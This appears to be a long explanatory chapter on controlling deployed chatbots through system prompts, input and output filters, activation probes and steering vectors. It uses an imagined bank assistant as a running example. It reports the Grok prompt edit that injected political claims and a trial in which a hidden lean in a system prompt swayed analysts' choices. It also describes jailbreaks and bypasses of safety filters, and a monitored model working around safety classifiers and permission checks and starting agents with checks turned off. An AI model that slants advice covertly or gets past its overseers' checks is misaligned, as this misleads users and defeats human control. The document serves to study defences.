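System prompts are easy to change, which helped OpenAI contain its sycophantic update in one night but also lets one person change what a chatbot tells everybody. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another about a baseball player's salary.

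xAI said that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that it violated the company's policies. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it. The company didn't disclose what happened to the staff involved. In February 2025 it had given a similar explanation after Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On that occasion an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change.

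While the altered prompt was producing these answers, CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote the claims. Grok answered no, but models' answers about their own rules are unreliable.

xAI promised more checks on employees' changes and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every alteration.

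### What a published prompt proves

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders object to its instructions, and a dated history shows when the wording changed. If a former employee or a court order later reveals a different prompt, the company also has to explain the difference.

But publishing a prompt does not prove that it is the one in use. One reason is that the published prompt may be a template, with variables that software fills in for each request. Some variables are harmless, such as the date or the customer's name. But suppose the bank's published template ends with a variable for "current product guidance", and an employee fills it with an instruction to speak warmly of the bank's own funds. The assistant's behavior changes for every customer even though the published template stays the same.

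The live prompt can also differ from the public copy. The Grok edit bypassed xAI's internal review. If staff publish a prompt as one step of such a review, an edit that skips the review leaves the public copy unchanged. Automatically copying the live prompt to the repository would help against a rogue employee, but not against a company that wanted to mislead. To rule out deception by the company, an outsider needs evidence from the machine that produced the answer, such as attestation.

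OpenAI has instead pledged never to use system messages in its own products, including ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision left this and related commitments unchanged. The pledge does not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and users can't check for themselves whether OpenAI keeps it.

### A hidden lean

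Grok's users noticed the edit because its effect was absurd. A prompt that tilts answers toward one of two reasonable options would be much harder to spot. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomized trial of such a tilt for Anthropic and published it in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026.

They recruited 50 professionals who specialize in estimating cause and effect from data. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory program for farmers and recommend whether to extend it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, notes that the farming cooperative was fictional and lists the five decisions, each with two defensible options:

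- measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs
- adjust for differences in the farms' levels, or compare changes over time between the two groups
- cover all member farms or only those enrolled in the program
- count every farm equally or weight farms by production
- recommend rolling out the program or discontinuing it

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favor for each participant and each decision. The agent argued for that option as well as it honestly could, and the participants didn't know it had an assigned preference. *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (Lasser, 2026) describes this preference as a covert lean in a system prompt.

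On the first four decisions, participants' choices matched the agent's lean 86% of the time; they would have matched about half the time if the lean had no influence. Participants were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent leaned toward it than when it leaned toward the other. The lean also made participants 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

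Its direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the analysis. In an exploratory calculation, the leans on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion for slanted advice would have missed most of this influence.

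The participants' own accounts gave little indication that the agent had influenced them. They mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options in the experiment were always defensible, so going along with the agent was a reasonable way to save time, and the result doesn't show that a prompt can lead experts into error. Lasser also points out that the task had low stakes and little to do with anyone's values, and suspects that people would resist more where they cared about the outcome. The worry is what happens when many people use the same product. Fifty analysts working alone would lean in different directions, and their differences would partly cancel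 out, but a shared system prompt would push them all the same way.

Turner's remedy is for users to give the agent a file of standing instructions to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. That seems worth doing, but the deployer's instructions normally take priority over the user's, and users who can't see the deployer's prompt can't tell whether it conflicts with their own instructions.

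### Writing and checking the bank's prompt

The bank should probably sort its rules by how visible a violation would be. A program can check every answer for length, language or a missing offer of an appointment, and prompts seem to work fairly well for such rules. Violations of "Be impartial about our own products" are harder to see, because each answer may look fine on its own. To test that rule, the bank would have to compare many answers about its own funds with answers about its competitors' funds, and repeat the comparison after every change to the prompt or the model. A prompt alone isn't enough for rules where a single violation could do serious harm.

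The bank should store the complete text the model received for each answer, including the values the software inserted for the variables. The templates alone would not let the supervisor reconstruct what the assistant was told on a given morning. Customers do not see any of this text by default. The bank could publish its prompt, or at least state on the chat page that it has told the assistant not to discuss investments. A customer who gets a refusal would then know that it reflects the bank's policy, not a judgment about gold.

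## Filters that screen requests and answers

A system prompt works only if the main model follows it. A filter runs as a separate program, so it can block a recommendation to buy gold even when the model has ignored a bank's instructions not to give one. But filters miss some forbidden texts and flag some harmless ones. When forbidden requests are rare, most of what a filter flags can be harmless.

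### From a written policy to a decision

Building a filter starts with a written policy on what to block and what to allow. The bank might block recommendations of particular funds and allow explanations of what a fund is. Anthropic calls such a policy a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character.

Next, developers gather examples to train a classifier. Real requests won't cover every forbidden question in every phrasing, so developers have a language model write synthetic examples of both forbidden and permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of these filters are versions of Claude Haiku, a small language model, fine-tuned on synthetic data.

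The trained classifier gives each text a raw score z, which software can convert into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software blocks, reroutes or just records the text. The threshold and the action are settings, and changing them requires no training.

Filters also differ in what they read. An input filter runs before the model has written an answer, and an output filter that reads only the answer lacks the context of the request. For example, "Yes, I'd put about a third of it there" is investment advice if the customer asked about gold, but harmless if she asked about packing a suitcase. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use an exchange classifier, which reads both the request and the answer. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, so it can stop the answer partway.

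### Rare harm and the threshold

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter detects 95% of harmful requests and has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags one harmless request in 200. It catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the roughly 5,100 flagged requests, only about 2% are harmful. In general,

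share of flags that are harmful = d·h / (d·h + f·(1 − h))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and h is the share of all requests that are harmful.

The filter is still useful, because a flag raises the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 54. But a company that treated every flagged user as an attacker would be wrong 98% of the time.

The same filter's flags would be correct much more often at the bank. If 2% of customers' requests ask for investment advice, the filter catches 19,000 of the 20,000 such requests in every million and wrongly flags 4,900 others, so about 80% of its flags are correct.

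To see what moving the threshold does, suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the harmful curve further to the right. In the original example, three thresholds would give these results:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of 999,900 | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 82 | about 500 | 14% |
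| Middle (the example above) | 95 | about 5,000 | 2% |
| Low | 99 or 100 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches four or five more harmful requests but flags 45,000 more harmless ones. A developer might accept that tradeoff if each missed request could help someone make a weapon, but it would be unreasonable for a rule about savings accounts.

A better classifier eases this trade-off. If better training moved the two curves 20% further apart, the filter could still catch 95 harmful requests while flagging only about 300 harmless ones.

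Developers choose thresholds in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues set most of theirs so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold that minimizes

Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

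where e_i is the filter's error rate on dataset i. The weight w_i is 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless requests about cybersecurity. A false positive rate of 1% among ordinary users therefore counts as much as one of 25% among people doing legitimate security work.

### The computing cost of a second reader

A filter that is itself a language model has to process much of the same text as the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai.

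The exchange classifier was harder to get past than that generation of filters but took about 50% more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues then added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to the larger one, which makes the decision. Because a flag from the small classifier only triggers a second check, it can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying many users.

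This arrangement, called a cascade, cut the computation needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. Part of this reduction came from newer models and more efficient software. The updated large classifier alone reduced computation threefold.

### Probes that read the main model's activations

A probe is a much cheaper kind of filter. It does not process the text again, because it uses the activations that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which computes a score for each token t:

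z_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t, joined from all the model's layers, and w and b are trained numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, about 21,000 times fewer than the roughly 8 billion needed by a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

Each of the probe's training examples has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may start innocently. If training treated every token in a harmful exchange as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens and base the training mostly on the places where its harm scores are highest. The averaging also keeps one odd token from triggering a flag.

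The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to get past Anthropic's safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time. The probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

The final system runs the probe on everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. For those exchanges it combines the two scores:

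z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying people to attack each one. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier filters | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
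|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. If the earlier filters still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

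The evidence on robustness is weaker. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is hard to distinguish from two in 226,000. Nobody got all eight answers from it in about 1,700 hours of attacks. Experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across most questions in a field, against the two-stage cascade, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

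Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack on the earlier filters and to 49% under another. The gap between these scores suggests that attackers could find techniques that reduce the model's performance less.

Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 overstates what the new design achieved, because the earlier design refused only 0.073% when they rebuilt it. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

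Kramár and colleagues studied the harder problem of detecting requests for cyberattacks, which can closely resemble ordinary security work. They compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models prompted to classify each request.

| Filter | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
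| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
| Probe selected by the researchers | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |

The simple probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. One harmful sentence barely changes the average of a prompt that also includes several code libraries. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

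The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted language models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of requests that the probe classified least confidently, the two together made fewer weighted errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind has since put probes into Gemini products. Probes are still weak against determined attackers. The selected probe missed 42% of automated attacks designed to avoid detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

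A bank that rents its model needs the host's cooperation to use a probe, as it does for steering. A probe is also specific to the weights it was trained on, so an update to the model may require a new probe. A separate classifier can stay in place even when the bank changes models.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are two configurations of the same model weights. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra filters. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, to a small group of vetted organizations that defend important software.

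Anthropic had held back the previous model of this class from general release because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The company also worried about help with dangerous biological research. In both fields, an expert's legitimate question may be identical to an attacker's, so a filter that blocks the attacker will also block some experts.

Fable 5's new filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). They also covered work on building frontier AI models, such as designing the computing systems to train them. Anthropic used a different, hidden safeguard for this last area at launch, but replaced it with a visible fallback within days. An older filter continued to block a narrower set of requests about chemical and biological weapons.

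What happened to a flagged request depended on how the user reached the model:

| Access | What happened to a flagged request | What the user or developer learned |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered it | A notice said which model had answered |
| API (the interface for other companies' software), by default | The system blocked it | The response gave a reason and a category |
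| API, with automatic fallback switched on | A designated fallback model answered it | The response recorded the fallback |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answered it, and nobody could switch this off | The session recorded the fallback |

If the bank built its assistant on the API and did nothing else, a customer whose question triggered a filter would get no answer. The bank's software would have to handle the block itself or switch on the fallback.

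The filters greatly lowered scores on two cybersecurity tests. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports Anthropic's results, in which Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and scored 83.8% on CyberGym, another security benchmark, while Fable 5 scored zero on both.

Anthropic ran those tests with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests, and did not try to evade the filters. In the apps, a user with the same task would have received Opus 4.8's answer, so the product's actual ability was close to Opus 4.8's.

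Tests that included attempts at evasion also had favorable results for Anthropic, though less conclusive ones. An outside program that paid people to find bypasses produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

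### The safety margin and its cost to users

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company set the filters to block many requests it believed were harmless. The filters block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as requests to find vulnerabilities, which could serve defense or attack. They also block some probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

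A wide margin catches more harmful requests, as lowering the threshold does in the illustration. It also makes small failures less dangerous, because someone who gets slightly past the filter's boundary may reach only material that Anthropic blocked as a precaution.

In June, Amazon researchers found a way to have Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Their report led to US export controls and to a suspension of both products from June 12 until July 1. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 and other, less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. These results suggest, as Anthropic argues, that the bypass gave an attacker little of value, although the company had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion.

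The margin inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, but it suggests a far broader filter. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company acknowledged that it might reroute legitimate scientific and security work, and expected this to happen less often as testing continued.

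An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users are affected. Box points out that security teams are not a representative sample of users. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5's filters rerouted his routine work responding to incidents and analyzing evidence. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Mowshowitz, calls the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad. The breadth was deliberate, since Anthropic had arranged for most requests about biology and chemistry to go to Opus 4.8.

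Filters can also interrupt work that seems unrelated to the danger. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed to a footnote in Anthropic's results for the next version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through a computer's command line, because of its cybersecurity filters. According to paddo, the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Customers who use Fable 5.1 for ordinary programming could therefore get weaker results on some tasks.

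### Revisions between June and November 2026

Anthropic revised the cybersecurity filter during the June suspension by training a new classifier, which blocked the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology filter in August. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

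After the change, Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and give doctors more help. It still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic explained that such research is hard to classify, giving the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

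The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate, because Anthropic could have achieved it by moving the threshold and missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gave no detection rate from before or after the change. The classifier probably improved, given the detailed rewriting, but an outsider can't tell by how much.

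Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, again with the same weights as its Mythos counterpart. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release, the new cybersecurity filter let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the model was more capable. It said the filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but was still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The biology filters were the same as Fable 5's.

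Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the changes partly as a response to customers' feedback. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, Anthropic said false positives fell by 60%. However, the system card defines a false positive as a use that the filter is not intended to block. A harmless request inside the deliberate safety margin may therefore not count, so users may not have seen a 60% drop in blocked harmless requests.

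Anthropic kept the arrangement in version 5.2, released on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programs.

### Control without changing the capability

Filters are the most practical control in this case because Anthropic could revise them without retraining the main model, Fable 5. It did so between June and August, when it repaired one filter and narrowed another.

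Filters can also vary between customers who use the same weights. Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters still on. The bank could likewise keep its rule against investment advice when customers use the model and lift it when its own advisers do.

A flag also leaves a record, so the bank could use the API's refusal categories to count how often each filter interrupts its customers and check whether the blocked questions were harmless. Refusals that come from training would be much harder to count, because someone would first have to recognize them among the answers.

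A filter can act only on what passes through it, and an attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect such patterns. This reduces users' privacy. ITPro reports that the company has since announced a version for businesses in which the customer controls the stored data.

A model working as an agent can also interfere with the controls around it. Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases, together with those in which the model launched other agents with permission checks turned off, made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

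The most serious limitation of filters is that they leave the capability in the weights. Mythos 5's test scores show what the weights behind Fable 5 can do without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unfiltered biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has unfiltered access to it, because the download does not include the filters on the developer's servers.

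## Steering activations and token probabilities

Steering changes how the main model writes by altering the numbers in its calculation while it generates an answer. A filter can't do this, but it can pass the answer, block it or send the request to another model.

### Adding a direction to the activations

The bank's steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of texts, one in which an assistant declines to give investment advice and one in which it gives some. Engineers often record the activations at the last token of each text. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a formula equivalent to

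v = (1/n₁) Σ a(x₁) − (1/n₂) Σ a(x₂)

where a(x) is the list of activations for text x, the first sum runs over the n₁ texts that show the wanted behavior, and the second runs over the n₂ texts that don't.

Suppose the list had only three numbers. If the declining texts average (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) and the advising texts average (0.1, 0.3, −0.4), then v is (0.8, −0.1, 0). The third number is the same in both averages, so it cancels. Apart from the behavior, the two sets should therefore be as similar as possible. If the declining texts were also more formal, v would make the assistant more formal too.

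The software then adds v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations h at one layer while the model writes: h′ = h + αv. With h = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and α = 2, the new activations are (2.0, 0.3, 0.1), which the remaining layers use. The engineer has to find a suitable layer and strength by experiment.

The effect of α can be abrupt. Bigelow and colleagues model the probability of a behavior as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−L))

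where L is a sum of the model's initial tendency, a contribution from steering, and a contribution from examples in the prompt. When L rises from −4 to −2, the probability goes from 2% to 12%. Another rise of the same size takes it to 50%, and a third to 88%. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about personality traits and up to 128 examples in the prompt. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98.

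If the same is true of ordinary conversation, a strength the bank tested in short chats could have a very different effect in a long one, because earlier messages also contribute to L.

### Adding a bonus to token scores

Logit steering acts later, after the last layer has produced a score for every possible next token:

z′ = z + λs

Here z is the list of logits, s assigns a number to each token in the vocabulary, and λ sets the strength. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.20, and the software adds 1 to its logit and leaves the others alone. Its new probability is

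p′ = 0.20e / (0.20e + 0.80) ≈ 0.54 / 1.34 ≈ 0.40

The other tokens share the remaining 0.60 in their old proportions. The same bonus raises a token from 0.01 to only about 0.03, so it matters most where probability was already split among several tokens.

Choosing s is difficult. The bank could subtract a large number from the logit of "buy", but the assistant could still recommend gold in other words, and it would have trouble explaining how to buy foreign currency. A fixed list of token scores controls which words the assistant uses, so it suits rules about style better than rules about content. Dong and colleagues' method for amplifying a system prompt is more flexible because it recalculates s at every step from the difference between two sets of logits.

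In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) derive s by comparing how often each token appears in, say, polite and impolite texts. At each step, their method, SWAI, takes the tokens to which the model already gives a reasonable probability and adds a fixed bonus to those most typical of the target style.

SWAI was used to make Llama 3.1 8B write at an elementary, intermediate or advanced reading level. The text matched the requested level 85% of the time, compared with 37% with prompting and the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy on reading level peaked at a bonus of 1.5 and fell at higher values. On politeness, accuracy rose from 57% to 77%, but the text became less natural by a standard measure.

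The comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage because An and colleagues used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The results show that counting words can control style, but not that SWAI would beat a good prompt in an assistant trained to follow instructions.

### AxBench and the strength of simple prompting

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, put steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale. It asks a model to carry out an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into the answer. A second language model then scores the answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for how well it follows the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

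score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by just repeating the concept.

The table gives results for two of Google's small open-weight models, as compiled in *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026). Every method except prompting was trained on the concepts in the test, but with different instructions.

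| Method | What it changes | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights | 0.714 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | An adapter | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | Activations | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | Activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| HyperSteer (2025) | Activations | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompt Steering Replacement (2026) | Activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |
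| FLAS (2026) | Activations | 1.025 | 1.185 |

Prompting beat every steering method in the original study. The difference of means, the simplest and probably best-known way to build a steering vector, scored less than a third as high as prompting on either model. Increasing the vector's strength made the target concept more prominent in the answers but made them less fluent and less relevant.

Fine-tuning did no better than prompting either. In this test, though, each fine-tuned model was trained on only 72 examples per concept, far fewer than a developer would use to shape an assistant.

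Later in 2025, HyperSteer, a trained network that produces a steering vector from a written description of a concept, slightly outscored prompting. It lost this lead on concepts it had not been trained on, scoring 0.608 on the smaller model against 0.762 for prompting.

### Two methods that caught up

Heyman and Vandeputte asked why prompts work so much better than steering vectors. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes them by the same amount at every token.

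Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement, therefore lets the strength vary:

h′ = h + α · c(h) · v, where c(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The trained numbers w and b determine how strongly to steer at each token, given its activations h. If w · h + b is negative, the software leaves that token's activations unchanged. In the best version, every layer has its own v, w and b, all trained to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt would cause. The bank would therefore need a working prompt before it could build a replacement for that prompt.

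This version beat prompting on AxBench because the concept came through more strongly, but the smaller model's answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. It was also slightly better than prompting at giving two Llama models traits such as sycophancy. It was clearly better with Qwen2.5-7B, where the average trait score rose from 72 to 84 out of 100 at the same level of coherence.

Formatting rules were harder. Heyman and Vandeputte tested four models on rules such as dividing an answer into two sections. One reason for the difficulty is that a single direction can represent "use sections" but not the number of sections. The best results came from combining the two controls:

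| Control | Formatting rules followed, across four models |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 62–86% |
| Token-specific steering at one layer | 55–66% |
| Both together | 83–93% |

Adding steering to the prompt made the text less coherent in all four models, by between 0.2 and 6 points out of 100.

Jin and colleagues went further and replaced the vector with a small neural network. Their method, FLAS, takes a description of the concept in ordinary words and moves the activations in three steps:

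h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/3) · u(h_k, t_k, concept)

The network u computes a new direction at each step from the current activations, the time t_k and the description. T sets the overall strength. With a single step, the score on new concepts falls from 1.015 to 0.837 on the smaller model, so changing direction partway seems to help.

Because the network takes a description of the concept as input, an engineer can steer toward a new concept without more training. On concepts absent from its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting on Gemma-2-2B, but only 1.113 against 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B. The lead on Gemma-2-9B could be noise, because the margin of error on the smaller model was about ±0.05.

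The larger model also follows prompts much better, which leaves steering less to improve on. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but there is little reason to assume that FLAS would beat prompting on today's leading models, which are far larger than either.

FLAS also gives up much of the simplicity that made steering attractive, though it remains a runtime control. It needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting. Its network has 98 million weights for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger one, while a steering vector is a list of numbers that fits in a few kilobytes.

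### Reliability and side effects

A researcher can choose the best steering strength for each test, but a deployed product usually has to use one setting. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a single strength for each method in advance. They then required the method to control the intended behavior consistently, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep working when they changed the wording or format of the input.

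They tested two common steering methods on four models against all three requirements, with refusal as the target behavior. None of the eight combinations of method and model met the first requirement. Four preserved the model's abilities, and only one kept enough of its effect under every change of input.

Results also varied widely between models. On a test of hallucination, difference-of-means steering raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 58% to 84% but left the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat at 58%. Steering with a vector extracted by a different method lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 28%.

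These are old and fairly weak models. Some of the apparent loss under altered inputs may also have come from their difficulty reading the altered text. The robustness score doesn't correct for this, because it compares each steered model only with itself on normal inputs. The failures on normal inputs are therefore the stronger evidence.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on more practical tasks. The table compares prompting with whichever steering method did best on each task. This makes steering look better than it would in practice, because a deployer would have to choose a method beforehand.

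| Task, success rate with prompting / best steering | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a simple rule about form | 95.6% / 39.3% | 90.9% / 28.0% | 89.9% / 34.0% |
| Decide correctly whether to use a tool | 40.5% / 42.0% | 41.0% / 29.2% | 65.7% / 46.3% |
| Decide correctly and then complete the request | 24.5% / 18.3% | 20.8% / 4.0% | 45.3% / 26.5% |
| Complete a task over several turns | 9.5% / 10.5% | 4.7% / 7.0% | 1.0% / 1.2% |
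| Judge whether an agent's action is safe | 46.9% / 48.3% | 51.1% / 46.1% | 48.9% / 51.1% |

The rules about form included writing in lowercase and avoiding commas. One rule required the answer to end with an exact sentence, and no steering method produced that ending even once on any model. A direction in the activations can make an answer friendlier, but it is a poor way to specify particular words.

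Steering could also make models worse at the task it was supposed to improve. Cai and colleagues tried to shorten the models' reasoning on mathematics problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, difference-of-means steering cut the length by 19%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 31%. Asking the model for shorter reasoning cut the length by 30%, and accuracy fell only to 47%.

Improvements did not transfer reliably to new problems either. One steering method raised Llama's score on a mathematics competition from 25% to 35% but lowered it on a harder one from 6.7% to 3.3%.

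Cai and colleagues did not test Prompt Steering Replacement or FLAS, which might have done better. Still, their results are a reason not to use an ordinary steering vector for the bank's rule without also testing whether the assistant still does its other work correctly, such as calculating loan payments.

### What steering offers a deployer

Steering is easy to adjust and reverse. The bank could use one strength for customers and another for its own advisers, or change the strength during a conversation. In its simplest form, steering also adds negligible computation. Adding a vector at one layer of a model the size of gpt-oss-120b takes 2,880 multiplications and additions per token, while the model uses about 5.1 billion weights to process each token.

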